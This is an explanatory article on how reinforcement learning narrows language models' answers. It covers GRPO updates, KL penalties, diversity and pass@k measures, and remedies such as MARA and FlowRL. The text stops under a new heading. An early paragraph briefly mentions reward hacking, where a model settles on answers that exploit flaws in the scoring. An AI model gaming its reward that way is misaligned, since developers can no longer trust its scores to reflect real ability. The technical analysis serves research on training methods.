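# Premature convergence and the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning for AI models

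## How reinforcement learning works and how diversity is measured

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of language models use it after a first phase of training on large amounts of text, to make the models follow instructions and improve at tasks such as mathematics and programming. As a side effect, a model that could once answer a question in many ways often ends up answering it in a few.

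Premature convergence occurs when a training run settles on one kind of solution before it has explored better or equally good ones. Mode collapse occurs when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few of the many good answers available. The two often occur together, but a model can also collapse onto the best answer, in which case the convergence isn't premature. In the worst case, the model collapses onto an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking).

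### One prompt, four answers, one update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over answers y, written π(y|x) and called the policy. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens this distribution during sampling.

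Training gives each sampled answer a numerical score called the reward. The raw reward is not very informative, since a score of 1 is expected on a problem the model always solves. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to get the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. An older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the second network's prediction with the average reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt.

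Suppose the prompt is "A rectangle has perimeter 20 and area 24. How long is its longer side?" and the model produces these four answers:

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Solves x² − 10x + 24 = 0, gets 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Solves the same equation, worded differently, gets 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Looks for two factors of 24 that add up to 10, gets 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Forgets to halve the perimeter, gets 18.7 | 0 | −1.73 |

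The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO computes each answer's advantage as (reward − mean) / standard deviation and gives that value to every token in the answer, including the harmless opening lines of the wrong one. The calculation doesn't depend on the method used, so the two correct answers that use the quadratic equation each get the same advantage as the one that uses the factor search, and the quadratic method is reinforced twice.

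If all four answers had been right, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing from its rewards. (The formula would also divide by zero, which is why *OR Else* (2026) puts a small floor under the standard deviation.)

For each token, the update divides the new policy's probability by the old policy's. The training objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage, so increasing the objective raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes. With a limit of 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain, nor does lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage below 0.8 times its old value. The program then draws new answers from the updated policy and repeats the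 cycle. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question, using a pool of about 144,000 questions.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO raises the upper clipping limit.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the language model on demonstrations of good answers. They then train a separate reward model on pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one. Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

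Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. The name refers to the source of the reward, not the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on mathematics problems with a learned reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1 used rule-based rewards for its reasoning stage and added preference-based rewards in the last stage.

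Both kinds of training often include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the distance is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all answers y,

and training subtracts β times this quantity from the reward. If the reference policy gave four answers a probability of 25% each and the trained policy puts everything on one of them, the divergence is log 4, about 1.39. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, total collapse onto one answer costs 0.07, which is not much beside a reward of 1.

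When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, β, performance fell, as they had expected, but so did the diversity of answers to a given prompt. The drop in diversity may be surprising, because a heavier penalty keeps the policy near a more varied model. Some RLVR work, including *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), omits the penalty.

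### Two borrowed terms

The term "premature convergence" comes from genetic algorithms, which search by keeping a population of candidate solutions, copying the better ones and altering the copies at random. Selection pressure is how strongly the copying favours the best candidates. The random alteration, called mutation, has to replace the variation that selection removes.

In *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)*, Foxabbott shows the balance between diversity and convergence by running an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 30 on a test function with many local minima. To pick each parent, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and keeps the fittest. With ten candidates per draw and small mutations, the population collapsed into a local minimum within a handful of generations and stayed there. With two candidates and large mutations, it kept moving without converging.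 With five candidates and mutations that started large and shrank, it found the global minimum.

The theory goes back to the 1990s and includes takeover time, a measure of how fast variety disappears. It is the expected number of selection steps, without mutation, until copies of the best initial candidate fill the population. For draws of two, replacing one candidate at a time, Foxabbott gives it as n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or about 119 replacements for a population of 30. With draws of three, the figure is 79. One of the field's remedies is fitness sharing, which divides a candidate's score by the number of similar candidates.

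The analogy with language models is reasonable but imperfect. Reward provides the selection, and random sampling provides the variation. But in a genetic algorithm the experimenter sets the mutation rate separately, whereas in reinforcement learning the variation comes from the policy itself, so it shrinks as selection proceeds. Jin and colleagues have roughly this concern in mind when they apply the term "premature convergence" to RLVR. A policy that has narrowed stops producing the unusual attempts from which it might have learned something better.

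"Mode collapse" comes from work on generative models, in particular generative adversarial networks, where an image generator may learn to produce only a few of the kinds of image in its training data. The phrase reached language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus had noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, strongly favoured 97, while the original base model spread its probability fairly evenly. The post originally attributed the difference to RLHF, but it now opens with a correction stating that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF.

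A follow-up post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not collapse onto 97 when given the same prompt. So the best-known early example was evidence about some other kind of fine-tuning.

Kirk and colleagues provided firmer evidence on RLHF in 2023 by comparing supervised and RLHF versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs, and the RLHF summaries of the same text varied much less in wording and meaning. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity, and they suspect this is because their measures handle long outputs badly.

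Both terms differ from "model collapse", which is the loss of diversity in models trained on model-generated text. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) discusses it under the name Model Autophagy Disorder.

### Measuring variety in the answers

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a loss of diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. Researchers therefore measure diversity separately, though different measures can give conflicting results.

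Of the diversity measures, **token entropy** takes the least computation. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. At a single step it equals −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, and researchers average it over the steps of an answer. It is zero when one token is certain and 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. Jin and colleagues found that token entropy correlated strongly with the variety of short word sequences in a model's answers during training, averaging 0.87 across four training settings. Both quantities describe wording, so the correlation is limited evidence that token entropy tracks other kinds of diversity.

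A model's outputs can lack diversity even when its token-level diversity is normal. A commenter on the second Conjecture post gave the example of an over-trained model that ended every story with a wedding party. Its next-token entropy could have been ordinary, since the events leading up to the party could still vary. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore measures token-level diversity and output diversity separately, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

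**Semantic diversity** compares the meanings of whole answers. Researchers usually measure it with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. Kirk and colleagues also used a language-inference model to count how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied one another. By that measure, the RLHF and supervised models were about equally diverse, even though their embedding scores differed a lot. Length also complicates these comparisons, because most such scores change with it and RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

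Diversity is harder to measure in mathematics. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two standard scores, one based on word pairs and one on embeddings, with annotators' judgments of whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Both scores missed real differences because correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever the method (the median word overlap was 61%). Both also exaggerated the effect of small rewrites, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, which could make two solutions with the same approach score as more different than two with different approaches.

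**Counting distinct methods** measures diversity directly. Lee and colleagues had a language model group correct solutions by approach, and reported the expected number of groups among N correct answers. The model agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. It is therefore about as reliable as the human standard, which is itself somewhat inconsistent. Models can also be compared with people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four models with a collection of human solutions and found that each model produced fewer distinct valid strategies, despite strong accuracy.

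Strategy counts from different studies aren't directly comparable. *DyJR* (2026) includes coherent but wrong attempts, which Lee and colleagues exclude. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) counts strategies among 32 correct answers per problem, and only on the 27 problems where every method compared could produce that many. Its count fell from 1.86 to 1.74 after GRPO. I would not rely on such a small difference from 27 problems, and the selection excludes the hard problems, where an alternative strategy might matter most.

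### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave it its standard form. Their estimator draws n answers, at least as many as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-answer selections that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.44, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. They used 200 samples for k up to 100. The margin matters, since the estimate gets noisy when k approaches n, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) points out.

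Pass@k rewards variety to some extent when k is large. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. But pass@k only measures whether at least one of the k answers is correct, so solving a problem by five methods scores no better than solving it by one. When Lee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO, pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 27.8% and pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the number of approaches among 16 correct answers fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

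Pass@k can also move in opposite directions at small and large k. For example, a model might solve each of ten problems 10% of the time before training, then always solve five of them and never solve the other five afterward. Its average pass@1 would rise from 10% to 50%, while its pass@50 would fall from about 99% to 50%.

| Answers allowed (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
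| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 6 | 47% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 50% |

Training has made the model five times better at solving problems on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve half of them even when someone can check a hundred answers and keep the one that works.

That second loss matters less if the untrained model's 10% success rate came from lucky guesses. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k increasingly reflects luck as k grows. One of their test sets had only 30 possible answers, and the untrained model reached 100% on it with 8,192 tries per problem. A program guessing uniformly among 30 numbers would score about 97% with just 100 tries. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its tries. In the example above, the untrained model meets that threshold on all ten problems at τ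 = 0.1 and on none at τ = 0.2, while the trained model meets it on five at every τ. High pass@k at large k is better evidence of ability on tasks where guessing rarely works, such as writing a program that must pass a good set of tests.

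## Why maximising reward concentrates a model on few answers

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model to a few answers in two ways. The objective may favour a narrow policy, in which case even a perfect optimiser would produce one. Or the updates may drift to a narrow policy even though a broader one would have scored just as well. The resulting models look the same, but a remedy for one cause may not work for the other. The two causes are easiest to tell apart in a very small case, with one prompt, a fixed list of possible answers, and one adjustable number per answer.

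### Two learning rules

Call the adjustable number for answer i its logit, z_i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

If answer i earns reward r_i, the expected reward is J = Σ p_k r_k, and the advantage of answer i is a_i = r_i − J. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, so the log odds of two answers, log(p_i/p_j), equal the difference between their logits, z_i − z_j. Comparing how fast the two logits change is therefore enough to show which answer is becoming more likely relative to the other.

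Plain gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on J. Raising z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

∂J/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i a_i,

so the log odds of i over j change at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, build their case on this formula. The factor p_i appears because a model learns about an answer only by sampling it, and it samples common answers more often.

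The other rule, the natural policy gradient, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities and not by how much it changes the logits. To do this it multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax policy, that matrix turns any list of numbers x_i into p_i(x_i − Σ p_k x_k). Applied to the rewards, it gives p_i(r_i − J), which is exactly the plain gradient. Inverting it therefore gives back the rewards, and the logits move at the rate

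dz_i/dt = r_i,

up to a constant added to all of them, which changes no probability. The log odds now change at the rate r_i − r_j. In terms of probabilities, the rule is dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − J). Biologists know this equation as replicator dynamics: a type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

If two answers start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the odds in favour of the better one grow as exp(0.1t) under replicator dynamics, reaching about 22,000 to 1 after 100 units of time. Under the plain gradient, they reach only about 15 to 1 in the same time. As the better answer becomes more likely, the average reward approaches that answer's reward and its advantage shrinks, so under the plain gradient the odds eventually grow only in proportion to time.

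The rules differ more when two answers earn the same reward. Replicator dynamics multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their odds never change. Under the plain gradient, the log odds change at the rate a(p_i − p_j), where a is the advantage they share. While a is positive, the more probable answer becomes even more probable relative to the other.

Real training follows neither rule exactly. A language model has no separate logit for each answer, it uses the same weights for every prompt, and its optimiser rescales the gradient. The plain rule is closer to what the code computes, while the replicator rule is closer to the idealised updates that theorists study. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study the update that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. This update multiplies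 the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so, like the replicator rule, it preserves the odds among correct answers.

### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues claim that when a model is trained to maximise expected reward, "collapse itself is unavoidable", even among equally good answers, and that the odds between answers diverge exponentially. They reason that the answer with the largest p_i a_i gains probability relative to the others, which makes its p_i a_i larger still, and that nothing in the objective can reverse this.

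A small numerical run can test this. Let a prompt have two correct answers, A at 30% and B at 20%, and one wrong answer at 50%. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Replicator dynamics would take A and B towards 60% and 40% and leave them there. Following the plain gradient gives this instead:

| Time | A | B | Wrong | Odds of A over B | Growth rate of the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
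| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 1.5 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 64.3% | 27.3% | 8.4% | 2.4 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 84.6% | 14.7% | 0.6% | 5.7 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 94.4% | 5.6% | 0.05% | 16.9 | 0.0005 |

B gains at first, because it takes probability from the wrong answer, and then loses most of its share to A. This shift towards A is in the direction Sinha and colleagues describe, and in this idealised case it never quite stops. In the long run, though, the odds of A over B grow roughly with the square root of time, not exponentially. After 1,000 units of time they are 17 to 1, whereas they would have been around 10²² to 1 if the initial growth rate had lasted. Growth slows because the advantage of a correct answer here equals the failure rate, which shrinks as the model improves.

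The weak step in the argument is inferring exponential growth from a positive growth rate, which is valid only if the rate doesn't fall towards zero. The paper's abstract adds to the confusion by describing the log odds as evolving linearly in the reward difference, which is true of replicator dynamics, where tied answers keep their odds. The separation is also "inevitable" only under certain conditions. If A and B start exactly equal, the plain gradient keeps them equal. If there is no wrong answer, the probabilities don't change. A KL penalty, as shown below, prevents the separation.

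Even so, the slow version of the effect could matter, because A's lead over B has almost quadrupled by the time the model in the table is right 99.4% of the time. Sinha and colleagues also observed a severe collapse in a small grid world with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early on, but later nearly 100% of its attempts went to the one with 35 paths. The experiment confirms that a head start can determine which of two equally rewarded outcomes a trained network favours, though it provides little evidence about how quickly this happens.

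### Why GRPO stops, and what chance does

In GRPO, the pull fades because more groups contain only correct answers. Every answer in such a group has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. At the third row of the table, about 95% of groups of eight would contain only correct answers.

These empty groups do not slow collapse any further. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update over all groups of size G is (1 − 1/G) times the exact gradient, so the mixed groups together produce the shrinking pull shown in the table. The division makes the updates from mixed groups larger when failures are rare. In the limit of large groups, it enlarges all the logit updates for a prompt by the same factor, so the model passes through the same rows of the table sooner.

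The calculation above describes the average update, but each actual update depends on which answers the model samples. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and a group of four contains three correct answers and one wrong one. Three samples can't split evenly between A and B, so one answer gets at least twice as much reinforcement as the other. One time in four, all three samples are the same answer. The model then samples its next group from the updated policy, and nothing restores the original odds.

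Population geneticists call this process drift, and it tends to remove rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight. Because the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, the logit of an unsampled answer doesn't change in the simple softmax model. The logits of the sampled correct answers rise, so the missing answer becomes less likely relative to them.

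Huang and colleagues isolate the effect of noise by removing the reward signal. In iterative self-distillation, as they call it, a model repeatedly samples answers from itself and trains on them, which amounts to giving every answer a reward of 1 with no baseline. The average update is zero, but entropy still falls in expectation because a random step away from an even split lowers entropy more than an equal step back raises it. If noise moves a 50–50 split to 60–40 or 40–60 with equal chance, the average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. They report the same decline when every answer gets a reward of −1, as their theorem predicts on average, even though punishing the most common answers might be expected to spread the policy out.

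The theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the model's parameters over the range of each update. With two answers and softmax logits, this holds only until the more common answer reaches a probability of about 82%. So the theorem explains more about how a balanced policy starts to favour one answer than about how it then converges on that answer.

Subtracting a baseline reduces this noise. If every answer received a reward of 1, GRPO would make no update. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards differ, Huang and colleagues found that the usual methods of estimating advantages slowed the loss of entropy, with similar reward on the training set.

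They also point out that a fall in entropy need not mean that correct answers have become less varied. If ρ is the share of correct answers, the total entropy is

H = h(ρ) + ρ H_correct + (1 − ρ) H_wrong,

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, and the other two terms measure the variety within each class. In their runs, wrong answers were usually several times more varied than correct ones by this measure. Suppose H_correct is 2 and H_wrong is 6. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% then lowers the total from 4.7 to 2.7 without any change among the correct answers. That part of the decline is just the model making fewer kinds of mistake.

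### The policy that a KL penalty asks for

A KL penalty changes the destination as well as the route. The objective becomes

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

To find the best policy, define

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖G). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals G. So G is the unique optimum, and the log odds of two answers under it are

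log[G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Replicator dynamics, started from π_ref and run for a time t, gives probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)t), which is the same formula with β = 1/t. Cutting the penalty's weight β to a tenth therefore has the same effect as letting selection run ten times as long.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the odds formula to argue that a loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem as posed. This is clearly true when rewards differ even slightly. Two answers with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 have odds of about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1. This matters most for RLHF, because a learned reward model almost never gives two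 answers exactly the same score. A gap of 0.1 may be only noise in the reward model, but at these values of β the optimal policy will almost never produce the lower-scoring answer.

Other researchers rely on the KL penalty to prevent collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train an error-writing model against an error-detecting one, and give both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, partly to avoid mode collapse. Whether a KL penalty preserves diversity in practice depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β. Because exp(r/β) is never zero, every answer that the reference policy could give keeps some probability at the optimum. But a training run that draws eight or 64 answers per prompt is unlikely to draw one with a probability of 1 in 22,000.

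Correct answers with equal rewards behave differently. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct answer 9%, another 1%, and wrong answers the remaining 90%. The optimum at different penalties is:

| β | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 9.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 20.9% | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 40.6% | 4.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.2 | 84.9% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
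| 0.05 | 90.0% | 10.0% | below 0.001% |

The odds are 9 to 1 in every row. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that no choice of β will raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one, and they count this as a second way the objective is built to collapse. The version published in 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, makes the stronger claim in its abstract that the objective induces collapse whatever the optimisation algorithm.

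When answers are tied, the optimum keeps the reference policy's imbalance between them but doesn't add to it, so "collapse" seems the wrong word. The rare answer in the table becomes ten times more likely than it was under the reference policy. More generally, with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum is at least as likely as the reference policy to solve each problem, so its pass@k can't be lower at any k. If a model trained this way does worse than its reference at large k, training hasn't reached the optimum, and the cause must be the updates, the limits of the model, or how the code implements the penalty.

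GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment supports the same conclusion. They asked a three-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded either digit equally. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single digit. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, but some settled on 2. The optimum would never favour 2 if the reference policy favours 1, so the runs that settled on 2 look like drift.

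The formula also doesn't explain why Kirk and colleagues found that a heavier penalty reduced diversity. Part of the gap between theory and practice may come from how the penalty is implemented. Programs can't sum over all possible answers, so they estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimators, −log ρ and ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the reference policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the current policy's. Both have the right average value. But GRPO adds the second one directly to the loss, and differentiating it there ignores how changing the policy changes which tokens it samples. The resulting gradient is biased, so GRPO doesn't optimise the objective above.

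In experiments on two models of seven and eight billion parameters, GRPO's version still trained stably. Subtracting the first estimator from the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, produced models that performed better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Putting the second estimator in the reward made training collapse.

### Binary rewards leave the choice open

Without a KL penalty, the tied case has infinitely many optima. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if a checker gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, any policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum. A model therefore scores 1 whether it always gives the first answer, splits evenly between the two, or splits 73 to 27. Since the objective is equal across these optima, the updates and chance determine where the model ends up.

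A KL penalty breaks the tie. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the remaining answers scaled up in proportion. In the example above, the filtered model gives the two correct answers probabilities of 90% and 10%. Of all the policies that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

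However, the filtered model's advantage is very small. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/0.10), or 2.30, compared with log(1/0.09), or 2.41, for a policy that always gives the first answer. At β = 0.01, this difference is worth 0.001 of reward, so a policy that keeps both answers but makes a mistake 0.2% of the time scores lower than one that always gives the first answer and never makes a mistake.

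Dymetman thinks language models face this kind of choice all the time. A model can give one answer reliably just by making each token of that answer likely after the ones before it. Reproducing the filtered model is harder because it requires the right probabilities at every point where correct answers branch, and a model that writes token by token can't represent some filtered distributions. When the model can't match the filtered distribution and β is small, the objective favours whichever achievable policy is most often correct, and those policies tend to be narrow. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction and doesn't claim to have proved it.

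In a toy example of the mechanism, the possible answers are the 27 sequences of three tokens from the set {0, 1, 2}, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are correct. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it picks the last. Dymetman trained this policy by exact gradient ascent at several values of the penalty β. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. It put 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1, and 99.6% at β = 0.01.

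The policy's limits explain the first stage of this narrowing. For the last token to match the first every time, each middle token has to belong to only one sequence, so a policy of this kind that is always correct can produce at most three sequences. The second stage, the most extreme part of the collapse in this example, seems to be an optimisation failure. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 would be just as correct as 000 alone and closer to the base model, so it scores higher at any β above zero, but gradient ascent kept only 000. Dymetman mentions such failures but sets them aside to concentrate on the limits of the model.

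### Changing the target

If the optimum is too narrow, one can design an objective with a broader one. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good answers. In each batch it takes the answers whose reward reaches a threshold, and picks as its anchor z the one most likely under the reference policy. Every good answer y then gets the reward

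r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

The added term exactly cancels the reference policy's preference. If the reference policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 9% and 1%, and β = 0.05, the rarer answer receives an extra reward of 0.05 × log 9, or 0.11, and the optimal policy gives both answers the same probability.

In the task with the digits 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both almost equally often while keeping to the required format. The results on open-ended questions were less decisive. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts and counted how many meaningfully different responses it gave in ten attempts. The base model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96, and MARA 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the kind of KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only 4.62 suggests an improvement. MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model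 not used in its training (1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32). Diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 under every method, including MARA.

In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, 4% more than the 6,569 found by the standard method, but its molecules weren't more varied in structure.

MARA's target gives equal probability to every correct text, so when answers are long, a method with more possible wordings gets more total probability. If one way of solving a problem has a thousand possible wordings and another has ten, the first gets a hundred times the probability.

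A different approach is to change the divergence used in the penalty. The standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), weights each answer by its probability under the trained policy, so an answer that the policy almost never gives contributes almost nothing. The forward version, KL(π_ref‖π), weights each answer by its probability under the reference policy, and it grows without limit as the trained policy's probability of any answer the reference policy can give approaches zero.

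Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use these mass-covering penalties in their DPH-RL method. It uses answers drawn from the initial policy to maintain the model's earlier abilities, which they compare to rehearsal. In experiments on mathematics and on writing database queries, it improved both pass@1 and pass@k and prevented the model from losing skills outside the training domain. Li et al. also say that the standard penalty speeds up the loss of diversity. The formula for its optimum doesn't support that in general, since the penalty pulls tied answers back towards their original odds. However, Dymetman's argument shows how the penalty could fail to preserve diversity in a model of limited capacity.

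GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that the choice of divergence matters much. They show that with a forward penalty the optimum is

β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tied answers still keep their reference odds, so a rare correct answer stays relatively rare. But their formula also implies a large difference when rewards are unequal. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 at β = 0.01, it gives odds of about 20 to 1, where the standard penalty gives 22,000 to 1. The answer that scores slightly lower keeps nearly 5% of the probability and will still turn up in samples.

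A model with limited capacity can lose accuracy when it is trained to cover every correct answer. In Dymetman's toy example, the policy that best covered the filtered model, as measured by forward divergence, also produced many wrong sequences. It was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. That policy conditions on only the previous token. A large language model is far less constrained, so the trade-off is presumably milder.

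The third kind of target makes an answer's probability proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 then have odds of about 1.1 to 1, and correct answers with equal rewards are equally likely. The drawback is that poor answers also get a share of the probability. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have rewards of 0.01 each, the good answer gets only about 9% of the probability. The idea comes from generative flow networks, which learn to sample outcomes in proportion to reward, and FlowRL adapts it to language models.

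The targets compare as follows, with β = 0.01 for the two KL penalties and a MARA threshold that both answers pass:

| Target | Odds for rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, equal reference probabilities | Odds for equal rewards, reference probabilities of 9% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | First answer only | Undetermined |
| Standard KL penalty | 22,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Forward KL penalty | 20 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
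| MARA | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Proportional to reward | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A broad target doesn't guarantee a broad model. Sinha and colleagues tested FlowRL on a grid with several equally good regions, and it collapsed onto one of them, as GRPO did. They also trained a four-billion-parameter language model on puzzles with many valid solutions and measured what share of the solutions it could find:

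| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% |

The researchers who ran these experiments used FlowRL as a baseline for their own competing method, IPS-GRPO, which divides each reward by how common the answer is. FlowRL's developers might therefore have got better results from it. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a method by the optimum of its objective.

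Huang and colleagues try to preserve the original proportions among correct answers, rather than make them equally likely. Their conditional KL penalty applies only to changes in those proportions, so the model is free to become more accurate. For each correct answer in a group, it computes how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training, on a log scale, and subtracts the average for the group's correct answers. Suppose one correct answer has gone from 9% to 63% and another from 1% to 7%. Both have become seven times as likely, so there is no penalty. If they had gone to 60% and 2%, the first would have grown faster than average and would lose reward, while the second would gain some.

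Huang and colleagues compared the conditional penalty with the ordinary one by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for 20 epochs. At settings where the two penalties preserved the variety of correct answers about equally well, the conditional one led to higher accuracy. The model trained with no penalty did well on problems similar to its training data, but its pass@k collapsed on the hardest test set. Even with the conditional penalty, the model lost some variety among correct answers, which Huang and colleagues attribute to different answers sharing the same weights.

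## How entropy falls during training and how it is held up

Most attempts to keep a policy's outputs diverse target token entropy, because a training program can measure it at every step and influence it through the updates for individual tokens.

### Which updates lower entropy

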